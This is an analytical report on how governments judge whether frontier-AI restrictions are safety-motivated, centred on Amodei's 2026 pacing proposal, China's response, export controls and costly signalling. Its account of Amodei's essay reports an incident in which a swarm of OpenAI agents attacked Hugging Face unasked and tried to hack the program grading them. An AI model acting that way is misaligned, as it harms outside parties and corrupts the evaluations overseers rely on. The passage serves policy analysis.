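# How states judge and verify the safety motives behind restrictions on frontier AI

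## What does it mean to verify a motive, and why do states want to?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Governments, companies and international bodies have proposed limits on it because they fear what such systems could do, or help people do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, discusses cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that escape human control. But limits on AI also shift money and power. They can hold back a foreign competitor or keep a leading country in the lead, so governments tend to ask what motives lie behind a proposal.

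The definition of "frontier AI" is itself disputed. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sets out two rival definitions. One covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, and the other covers only highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international body, defines the frontier by capability and sets no training-compute threshold. The choice of definition affects who is restricted. A limit on the most advanced models falls on the few countries at the front and those about to join them, while a limit on dangerous capabilities would still bind a model after better ones had overtaken it.

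A safety restriction is a limit on building, releasing or sharing AI that its author justifies by the danger it averts. The main forms are these:

- A compute threshold attaches a duty or a ban to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it as a proxy for risk, because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to write the rule they would prefer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a variant in which the trigger is a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing.
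- A limit on pace slows development or makes certain research proceed more cautiously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one in September 2026 so that safety measures could keep up, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.
- Testing before release makes deployment wait for an evaluation of what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management measures of this sort were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law.
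- A limit on access restricts who may use a model, or forbids its developer to publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
- An export control is a licensing rule or ban on sending listed goods, software or services abroad. For AI the goods are mostly advanced chips.

### Compliance, effect and motive

Suppose two rival states adopt an example rule from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The rule requires developers to test future frontier models for how much they would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk the tests reveal before deploying the model on a large scale.

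To check whether a state complies, an inspector would want to know whether its developers deployed the same model they tested and whether they held back models that failed. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify this, from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff. They conclude that states could eventually judge compliance with confidence, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

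Compliance with a rule does not show what the rule does. As the same paper points out, even if everyone knew for certain that a model had scored below a cut-off, it would take a separate analysis to show that the cut-off addresses the danger. The rule also affects the other party. A country that has to build the testing expertise from nothing might lose a year of sales, while one whose laboratories already run such tests loses little.

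A state may restrict frontier AI because its officials fear an engineered pandemic, or because they welcome the delay it would impose on a rival. A government with either motive could pass the same inspection, and the restriction would have the same consequences on the day it took effect.

A government can verify another's motive only by inference, watching what the other does and growing more or less confident about what it wants. This differs from verification in arms control. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations, but a motive provides no rule to compare conduct with. Baker and colleagues give inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that a state's declared uses of computing power are what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones. The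 second task is feasible, at least in principle, because inspectors can count chips. A state can also declare its reasons, but nobody can confirm that the list is complete.

### Three motives in one measure

A restriction on frontier AI can have a safety motive, which is to reduce danger; a protective motive, which is to shield home firms from competition or keep a national economic lead; or a strategic motive, which is to keep military or political power over rivals. Accusers often treat the last two as one, as Chinese state media did in September 2026 when they called American executives' slowdown proposals "self-serving" (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). The two should be considered separately because money or market access can make up for a commercial loss but does little for a state that fears military inferiority.

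A single measure can serve all three. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The stated purpose, quoted in the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop foreign actors from using this computing power to "threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

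That wording is mostly strategic, but someone who worried only about accidents and misuse could also support the rule, reasoning that fewer developers are easier to supervise. An American AI company with no interest in strategy or safety would benefit too, because its Chinese competitors would find it harder to rent computing power.

The motives can also depend on one another. Scher and Thiergart, whose concern is catastrophe, write that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, because the United States could then control frontier development through domestic law, at least in the short term. In this argument, the American lead is a means to safety. The Chinese government would have good reason to believe the argument is sincere, but just as much reason to object to it.

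Officials in the same government can also have different motives. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, lists several reasons why officials might distort trade in AI: pressure from business leaders to limit foreign competitors, a wish for leverage over other governments, a belief that only domestic suppliers ensure local control, and a judgement that national security requires impeding others. A rule may need approval from people who hold each of these views. Outsiders may also associate private companies with the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites evidence that Chinese military researchers connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind a champion Go-playing program, with the United States more broadly.

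### Baptists and bootleggers

The American economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of how sincere and self-interested people come to support the same rule. After joining a White House price-watching council in 1976, he found that many regulators already understood economics and that industry representatives sometimes feared losing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Regulators are also content because the laws are easy to administer.

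In a later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists supply a public justification, while the bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. He also noted that the Baptists care most about the broad principle, while the details matter to the bootleggers, who want to close the legal outlets but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking because it would lose them customers.

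One of his cases shows that a company's profit from a restriction is not evidence of whether the people who wanted the restriction were sincere. In the early 1990s American courts and agencies closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, and it employed biologists to look for owls on land it didn't own. After the closures lumber prices soared, and the company's earnings for one quarter rose 81 per cent on the year before.

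Suppose a government thinks a rival's proposal is equally likely to be protectionist or sincerely meant for safety. It estimates that 90 per cent of protectionist rules would profit the rival's own firms, but that 60 per cent of sincere ones would too, because a country with strong AI companies stands to gain from many of the rules it might write. Learning that the proposal would profit those firms then raises the probability of a protectionist motive from 50 per cent to 60 per cent (0.45 divided by 0.75). The numbers are invented and real motives can be mixed, but a gain is still strong evidence of protectionism only if a sincere government would probably have avoided it.

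One person can also play both roles. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observes that such alliances "need not be cynical", since people in an industry may share the campaigners' worries. Reason, a libertarian magazine, applied Yandle's label to AI after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an agency to license powerful systems. Altman may have wanted both safety and a barrier to entry, and we cannot learn from the label how much each mattered to him.

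Yandle extended the idea to states. When the European Union resisted a scheme for trading carbon credits that would have lowered American costs under the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, Yandle concluded that the EU had become a bootlegger. His evidence is thin. He shows that the European position would have raised a rival's costs, but a government that doubted the value of purchased credits would have taken the same position.

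### Why compliance is not enough

A state's motives would matter even if inspectors could settle whether it obeys a rule. Frontier AI changes too fast for any agreement to spell out every later decision, and a state's motives help others predict how it will make the decisions left open.

The way a government revises a restriction can indicate its motive. As algorithms improve, developers get the same ability out of less computation, so compute thresholds have to be adjusted repeatedly. Scher and Thiergart expect that limits may also have to shift from a model's main training run to later stages. A government concerned about danger would tighten the rule when smaller models became dangerous and relax it for models that proved harmless, even where that helped a competitor, while one that wants to shelter its firms would tighten it readily but be slow to relax it.

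Interpretation and enforcement also leave room for motives other than safety. The weapons-testing rule above depends heavily on the word "unmanageable", which whoever applies the rule can interpret strictly for foreigners. Under the November 2026 chip rule, American officials may require a licence simply by informing a party that its items present an unacceptable risk of restricted use, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA reported that the Commerce Department also said it could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Import restrictions can protect domestic producers whatever their purpose.

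Another question is when a restriction will end. Yandle argued that a rule produced by a hard-won political bargain is difficult to reform because removing it would hurt those who gained from it, though he allowed that new technology or information can break the bargain. A state asked to slow down on the promise that limits will lift once safety research has caught up probably worries most that they will stay in place. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. A state that slows down with a partner faces a similar risk if the partner never meant to let the limits lapse.

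### The argument that motive is irrelevant

Some would ignore motives and judge states by their conduct and effects. Aaronson comes close to this when she describes AI policies that discriminate against foreign firms "with or without direct intent". Her examples include European and Indian privacy laws, which she thinks can distort trade even though legislators meant only to protect personal data. A company that loses a foreign market loses the same revenue whether the legislature acted out of greed or fear. The R Street Institute similarly argues that even when a coalition is sincere, compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and newcomers.

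Much of this view is right. Effects can be measured, and a state harmed by a restriction can ask for compensation or a redraft without proving bad faith. Motives are less stable, since they change when governments change. An accusation of bad motive is also easy to make and nearly impossible to refute, so a state that dislikes restraint can use it against any proposal from a country with a strong AI industry. Trade tribunals face the same difficulty when they decide whether a safety rule is a disguised restriction, one that claims a legitimate aim but serves to restrict trade.

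The argument for judging rules by their effects is weakest where a rule gives the state that wrote it discretion. Two rules with identical effects today can diverge within a year if one state is waiting for evidence and the other is trying to gain market share, and judging them by effects would reveal the difference only after the harm was done. How much motive matters therefore depends on how the rule is drafted. A one-year limit with a fixed number, a fixed end date and open inspection requires very little trust, while an open-ended licensing power held by one state requires a lot. Other states will speculate about the motive behind such a power even if theorists consider motive irrelevant.

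### What a government can look at

Nobody can observe a motive, so governments infer it from a few kinds of outward evidence. One is who bears the cost of a restriction. When the United States announced an earlier set of chip controls in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia attacked them as "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia's objection is evidence that Washington was not trying to protect its chip industry. It is much weaker evidence that Washington was not trying to protect American AI developers, who compete with the foreign firms that would have bought the chips, and it is no evidence against a strategic motive.

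A rule's design is often better evidence of the motives behind it. Yandle treats lighter duties for existing plants, and requirements to install a particular technology, as signs that bootleggers, the groups that stand to profit, influenced the rule. His best example is the 1977 US Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gas, on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states celebrated, because the rule removed much of the advantage held by western producers of cleaner coal. A limit on emissions would have protected air quality at least as well.

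States can also check whether a rule treats equal dangers equally. The 2026 chip rule newly requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they report monthly (the law firm Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). American ownership may lower the risk that chips leak to China, but it has little bearing on the risk that a developer cannot control its AI system.

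Finally, states can judge a government's motive by what it does when its rule starts to hurt its own firms. Keeping the restriction, or tightening it at home first, gives others some reason to believe in the danger it cites, while exempting its own companies gives them reason to doubt it. The motive is harder to judge when a government withdraws the rule. The United States never enforced the January 2025 controls that Nvidia opposed and formally rescinded them in November 2026. By then a new administration had replaced the one that wrote them, so the withdrawal may reflect industry pressure, a different view of the danger, or a judgement that the rule was badly designed.

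## Why did China call the 2026 proposals to slow AI self-serving?

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and the United States to hold China back. Chinese newspapers read the two requests together and concluded that the safety argument was a cover for American dominance. They had good grounds for seeing a strategic motive, because Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead. There is much less evidence that he is insincere about safety, or that he talks about it to protect his company's sales.

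### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Amodei fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

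He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, not that development halts. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would be worthwhile.

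The plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult, presumably because competition law is hostile to rivals who agree to hold back, and that it would need government support.
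3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

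### A slowdown limited by the lead

The trouble with China starts in the second step. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. He argues that if they slowed down more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

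On this reasoning, the size of the American lead determines how much time companies can spend on extra safety work. If they were nine months ahead, to use an invented figure, they could spend up to nine months on it without losing first place. To get the year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and he wants to try both.

According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei called on policymakers to deny China advanced chips, crack down on chip smuggling and prevent "unauthorized distillation", which means training a model on another model's outputs without permission. He urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". In a blunter passage, the one most quoted in China, he wrote that these measures, done well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly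 over the next 3-5 years". That quotation appears in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state outlet's version of a Global Times article.

If the budget argument is right, the curbs are part of the safety plan because they provide the time that the safety work needs. The American lead would then be a means to safety, as it is in Scher and Thiergart's argument.

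From Beijing's perspective, the plan leaves the export curbs in place whether or not China takes part. If China refuses, American companies slow down by less than their lead and remain ahead, while the curbs widen the gap. If China takes part, it accepts a limit on its own pace and still faces the curbs. Amodei made this explicit in November, when he described the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the obvious Chinese question of what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan contains no good answer, because it would have China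 limit its pace in return for only the shared benefit of lower risk.

### What the government said and what the newspapers said

Accounts of China's reaction tend to mix statements from government officials, state-run newspapers, and experts quoted in those newspapers. The accusation of self-interest came mainly from the newspapers and the experts.

The foreign ministry gave the most guarded response. Asked about the essay on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. In the reported remarks, he didn't accuse Amodei of seeking profit or deny that AI is dangerous.

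Two other Chinese statements came closer to an accusation, though neither was a reply to Amodei. China's Commerce Ministry said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", in response to an advisory in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation from American models. A top Chinese security official published an essay on 13 September that accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

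The phrase "self-serving" comes from coverage of a China Daily editorial of 14 September. The state-owned paper called the statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Straits Times reported two arguments from the editorial. The first is that American restrictions are moving from hardware to software because curbs on chips and equipment failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. The second is that three American companies were proposing to coordinate first and involve China later, which China Daily compared to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list. The second argument is better because whoever joins an agreement late usually has to accept terms that suit the founders, whatever the founders' motives were.

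Global Times, which is also state-run, had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the day before. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* soon attributed the phrase to Xi Jinping, although the Associated Press had found it in the newspaper's editorial. The error matters because a statement by Xi would commit the Chinese government to a view of American motives far more than a newspaper editorial does.

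The experts in Global Times went furthest. Xiang Ligang, an observer of technology policy, criticized Amodei for saying that global pacing requires cooperation with China while also wanting to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said the essay put AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into a single framework. He added that technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is.

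Other experts made a broader but weaker claim. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports their view that Amodei, who wants to slow down, and the American officials who reject a moratorium share a protectionist instinct. One of those officials, House Speaker Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Both camps do want to stay ahead. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as signs of protectionism, neither is evidence for it, because the experts would have drawn the same conclusion from any American position.

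### China's own warning

On the same day as the China Daily editorial, China released an updated AI safety governance framework. The Standardisation Administration of China wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The Straits Times reports that the framework describes AI as showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, which also worries Amodei. The framework also says that AI might develop at a speed and in a direction that people can't anticipate or control, and calls for vigilance.

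In a recent article, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

Chinese officials are very unlikely to have copied this concern from an essay that appeared two days earlier, because official standards documents take longer than that to write. So technical advisers to two governments, or at least to one government and one American company, seem to have reached a similar diagnosis separately. That makes it hard to argue that Americans invented the danger. But a Chinese official can agree that AI might escape control and still think the plan puts too much of the restraint on China. Guo's complaint about fearmongering fits that position if he meant fear of China rather than fear of AI.

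The overlap also doesn't prove that Beijing is ready to slow down. A government gives up very little by calling for vigilance, and a framework is much weaker than a limit on training.

### How well the charge of self-interest holds up

The charge is that the proposal was meant both to keep American power over China and to protect American companies, above all Amodei's own. Different parts of the proposal are relevant to each motive.

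| Part of the proposal | Whom it restrains | Motives it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic first, then other frontier companies | Safety |
| Coordinated limits on pace | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Safety; protective, if the leaders use it to freeze their ranking |
| Curbs on chips and chipmaking equipment | Chinese developers, and the companies that would sell to them | Strategic; protective for American AI developers; safety, if the lead pays for a slowdown |
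| Action against distillation | Mostly Chinese developers | Protective and strategic |
| Coordination with China | Both countries | Safety |

The strategic charge is correct. Amodei says he wants a large American lead and explains why, and Anthropic had said the same for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on the company's behalf, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also argued, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task now is to avoid wasting their advantage.

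The charge that the proposals protect American companies has some support. Shultz argues that distillation, as Amodei describes it, is a commercial concern and no threat to national security, and he has a point. If a Chinese company can cheaply copy what an American company spent heavily to develop, the American company loses money. Distillation can also spread dangerous abilities to developers who add no safeguards, so a safety motive is possible, but the company would want it stopped either way. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which can be read as expressing safety, commercial and national motives together.

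The history of Anthropic's position is evidence against the charge of protectionism. In December 2025 the company was already asking for tight chip controls, without proposing that anyone in the United States slow down. If it had only wanted to hold back Chinese competitors, it could have kept asking for those controls alone. The September essay added restraint on American companies, including Anthropic. A wish to contain China doesn't explain that addition, because slowing American industry would help China.

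In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic also became the only frontier company to refuse its models to any business with majority owners from China or another restricted region, wherever that business operates. This suggests the company will give up some revenue for its strategic views. The strength of this evidence depends on how much revenue it gave up, and outsiders don't know what those customers would have paid.

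Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Global Times, predicted that "No company will actually slow down." He thought each company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps towards his wider framework. These were concrete actions, but working with evaluators is different from training models more slowly, which is what Ma predicted no company would do. The proposal also leaves some room for his suspicion, because companies that slow down together keep their relative positions, so the leader would lose much less from a coordinated slowdown than from slowing down alone.

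### Amodei's reasons for treating China differently

A person could sincerely hold Amodei's reasons for restraining China more than the United States. He says that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks (the risks that AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend) that American companies are "carefully preventing". He argues that even if those projects avoid such accidents, a lead would let them dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He also doubts that anyone can easily verify whether an authoritarian government keeps its word. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

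The claim about accidents is the weakest. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and the framework of 14 September shows that at least some officials are concerned. The American half of the comparison is no stronger, because the incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company. He acknowledges in the same essay that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

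The military claim is more serious and harder to assess. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what "leading in AI" means. A country could have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals, energy and trained units that turn software into military force. A small advantage might also vanish with the next model release. Bauschard looks for an account of which capability would give one side power over the other, by how much, and for how long, and finds none.

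He also notices that the essay treats AI as something humans may lose control of when Amodei discusses accidents, but as a government's obedient weapon when he discusses China. Both could be true of different systems or at different times, but they favour different policies. If loss of control is the greater danger, China's cooperation is especially valuable and the curbs do harm by making it harder to get, whereas if Chinese military power is the greater danger, the curbs take priority. Amodei wants both the curbs and China's cooperation, but in the passages his critics quote, he doesn't say how many months of American lead he would trade for a Chinese limit on the pace of AI development.

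China can also turn his military argument against him. If a lead of a few years could allow one country to dominate another, then the lead he wants for the United States exposes China to the danger he describes. He would reply that democracies can be trusted with such power and the Chinese Communist Party can't. Many people outside China would agree, but no Chinese government will sign an agreement on that basis. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI with general human-level abilities, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If that warning is right, a very large American lead could reduce safety.

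### Suspicion inside the United States

Americans were suspicious of the proposal too. Amodei writes that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own benefit.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been talking up a market worth $30 trillion. His companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei is very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also thinks the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors fails, because the threat of serious government penalties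 backs the supervisors.

The share sale is ambiguous evidence. It gives Anthropic a reason to advertise how powerful its products are, as Liu suggested, but also a reason to keep quiet about loss of control, lawsuits and a slower release schedule, which could put investors off. Karpf's stronger point holds even if Amodei is sincere. An executive will find it difficult to give up a lead that his company has spent years building, and Amodei wants companies to set standards among themselves while legislation is pending (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

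Karpf and the Chinese newspapers would also want different remedies. Karpf wants governments to regulate the companies, which would restrict Anthropic more, while China Daily wants China included from the start. Their complaints differ, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

Some supporters answered the charge. Amodei took his slogan from "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that had circulated in the summer. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed the petition because he agreed with it and that every signatory he knows is sincere. He suspects that people allege ulterior motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. His account is good evidence about the people he knows, but it reveals little about chief executives' motives. It does show that the idea had support before Amodei attached a China policy to it.

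Chinese state media accused Amodei of serving American dominance, but President Trump accused the slowdown's supporters of endangering it. On 13 September he played down the calls for his administration to intervene, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. Both accusations came within about two days of the essay's publication.

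The accusations sound contradictory because each concentrates on a different half of the plan. Trump feared the slowdown, which would narrow the American lead if it came without tighter curbs, while China Daily feared the tighter curbs, which would widen that lead if they came without a slowdown. Amodei's claim to be neither reckless nor merely self-interested depends on governments adopting both halves, and he controls neither. Trump rejected the slowdown but shared Amodei's wish to keep China from catching up, though his record on that was mixed. NDTV reports that he was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and had held back from punishing the Chinese companies accused of distillation.

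### Doubts about China's openness

China's alternative raises the same questions about motive. Xi has called for a framework for global AI governance among developing countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials describe these efforts as sharing a technology that others would monopolise.

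They could also be good for Chinese business. Qi's article in Global Times quotes an analysis by the bank JPMorgan, which concluded that recent Chinese models came close to the American frontier while remaining free to download and much cheaper to run, and that China was "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution". NDTV reports that such models threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reports that a bid by the Chinese company Huawei to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government alarmed Washington, which rushed to make a counteroffer.

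An American official could describe China's openness much as China Daily described Amodei's slowdown, as a principle that suits the country proposing it. A rule that everyone should share benefits a country whose companies trail slightly in capability but lead on price, and hosting a new international organisation usually brings some influence over its agenda. Openness also raises a safety objection, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

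None of this shows that China's stated motive is false. Poorer countries do benefit from free models, and it would be inconsistent to treat commercial gain as proof of bad faith for China but not for American AI companies. Daniel Remler, who took part in the first US-China AI dialogue two years earlier as a State Department official, told NDTV that both countries see AI as one of the most important arenas of strategic competition, if not the most important. That is probably the safest assumption about both, though each may also worry about accidents.

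### What the two governments agreed

The governments agreed on much less than Amodei had proposed. On 25 September, after Trump received Xi at the White House, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A Chinese statement the next day used a different name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

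An incident channel is easy to agree on because neither side has to trust the other's motives. If an American or Chinese AI system accidentally attacks foreign computers, both governments gain from a quick explanation, since the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. China Daily had asked for something like this when it wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". Amodei also welcomed the hotline in his November essay.

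An incident-reporting channel and a dialogue don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, though, and they leave Lee's question about computing power unanswered. The US published its rule restricting China's access to rented chips on 16 November, three days before the US-China meeting in Shenzhen. Washington had kept the half of the plan that Chinese critics objected to and left out the mandatory slowdown. It did sponsor a voluntary accord with AI companies, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

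In his second essay, he proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. These would restrain American developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wants only foreigners to slow down. But he also repeated that a pause is undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so his position kept the asymmetry that had offended Beijing.

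He defended Anthropic's good faith by saying that it had sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was only partly persuaded in early December. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes faces circumstances that force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see.

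## What do the costs of a restriction reveal about its author?

When Amodei defended Anthropic's good faith by pointing to the revenue it had given up, he relied on what political scientists call costly signalling. Observers treat the losses that a company or a government accepts as evidence of what it wants. A restriction on AI provides such evidence only if a sincere state would accept the losses and an insincere one would refuse. Large losses don't guarantee that, and larger losses sometimes make the evidence worse.

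### A speech and a cap

Cheap talk is a statement that costs sincere and insincere speakers equally little, so it proves little about their motives. A separating signal is an act that a sincere state would take but an insincere one would find too costly. Most real acts fall between the two. The numbers in the example below are invented for illustration.

Suppose 100 states propose limits on frontier AI. An observer thinks 40 of them sincerely fear the danger and the other 60 want something else. An official from one of these states gives a speech about catastrophic risk. The observer expects 95 per cent of sincere states and 90 per cent of insincere ones to give such a speech, which makes 38 sincere states and 54 insincere ones. The speech therefore raises the chance that this state is sincere from 40 per cent to 38 in 92, or about 41 per cent.

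Suppose the state instead accepts a cap on its own firms, much as the United States once offered to open its civil nuclear plants to inspection. The observer expects 70 per cent of sincere states and 20 per cent of insincere ones to do this, which is 28 of the 40 sincere states and 12 of the 60 insincere ones. The chance that the state is sincere rises to 28 in 40, or 70 per cent. If the state refuses the cap, the chance falls to 12 in 60, or 20 per cent, because 12 sincere states and 48 insincere ones would have refused.

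When a state accepts a cap, only the ratio between the percentages of sincere and insincere states that would accept it matters to the observer's estimate. A much harsher cap, which 7 per cent of sincere states and 2 per cent of insincere ones would accept, also raises the estimated chance that an accepting state is sincere from 40 per cent to 70. But nearly every state would refuse that cap, and the observer would learn almost nothing from a refusal, which would lower the estimate only to 39 per cent.

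The percentages are the weak point, because no observer has 100 proposing states to count. Two officials could agree about every clause of a cap and still disagree about whether 20 or 50 per cent of insincere states would accept it. At 50 per cent, acceptance raises the estimate only to 48 per cent. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) similarly argues that an AI company's declaration of ethical intent can't work as a signal unless the companies that make such declarations reliably act on them.

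### Four ways to pay

Most research on costly signals between states has used two categories that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1997, tied hands and sunk costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) defines them by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. These distinctions allow four combinations, so the paper adds installment costs and reducible costs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

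- Tied hands: the state pays later, and only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test AI models. A government that keeps the commitment pays nothing for having made it in public, while one that drops it loses face with voters or allies.
- Sunk costs: the state pays at once and can't get the money back whatever it does. One example is heavy investment in facilities for testing AI.
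- Installment costs: the state pays over time, again whatever it does. Examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for how data centres use their chips.
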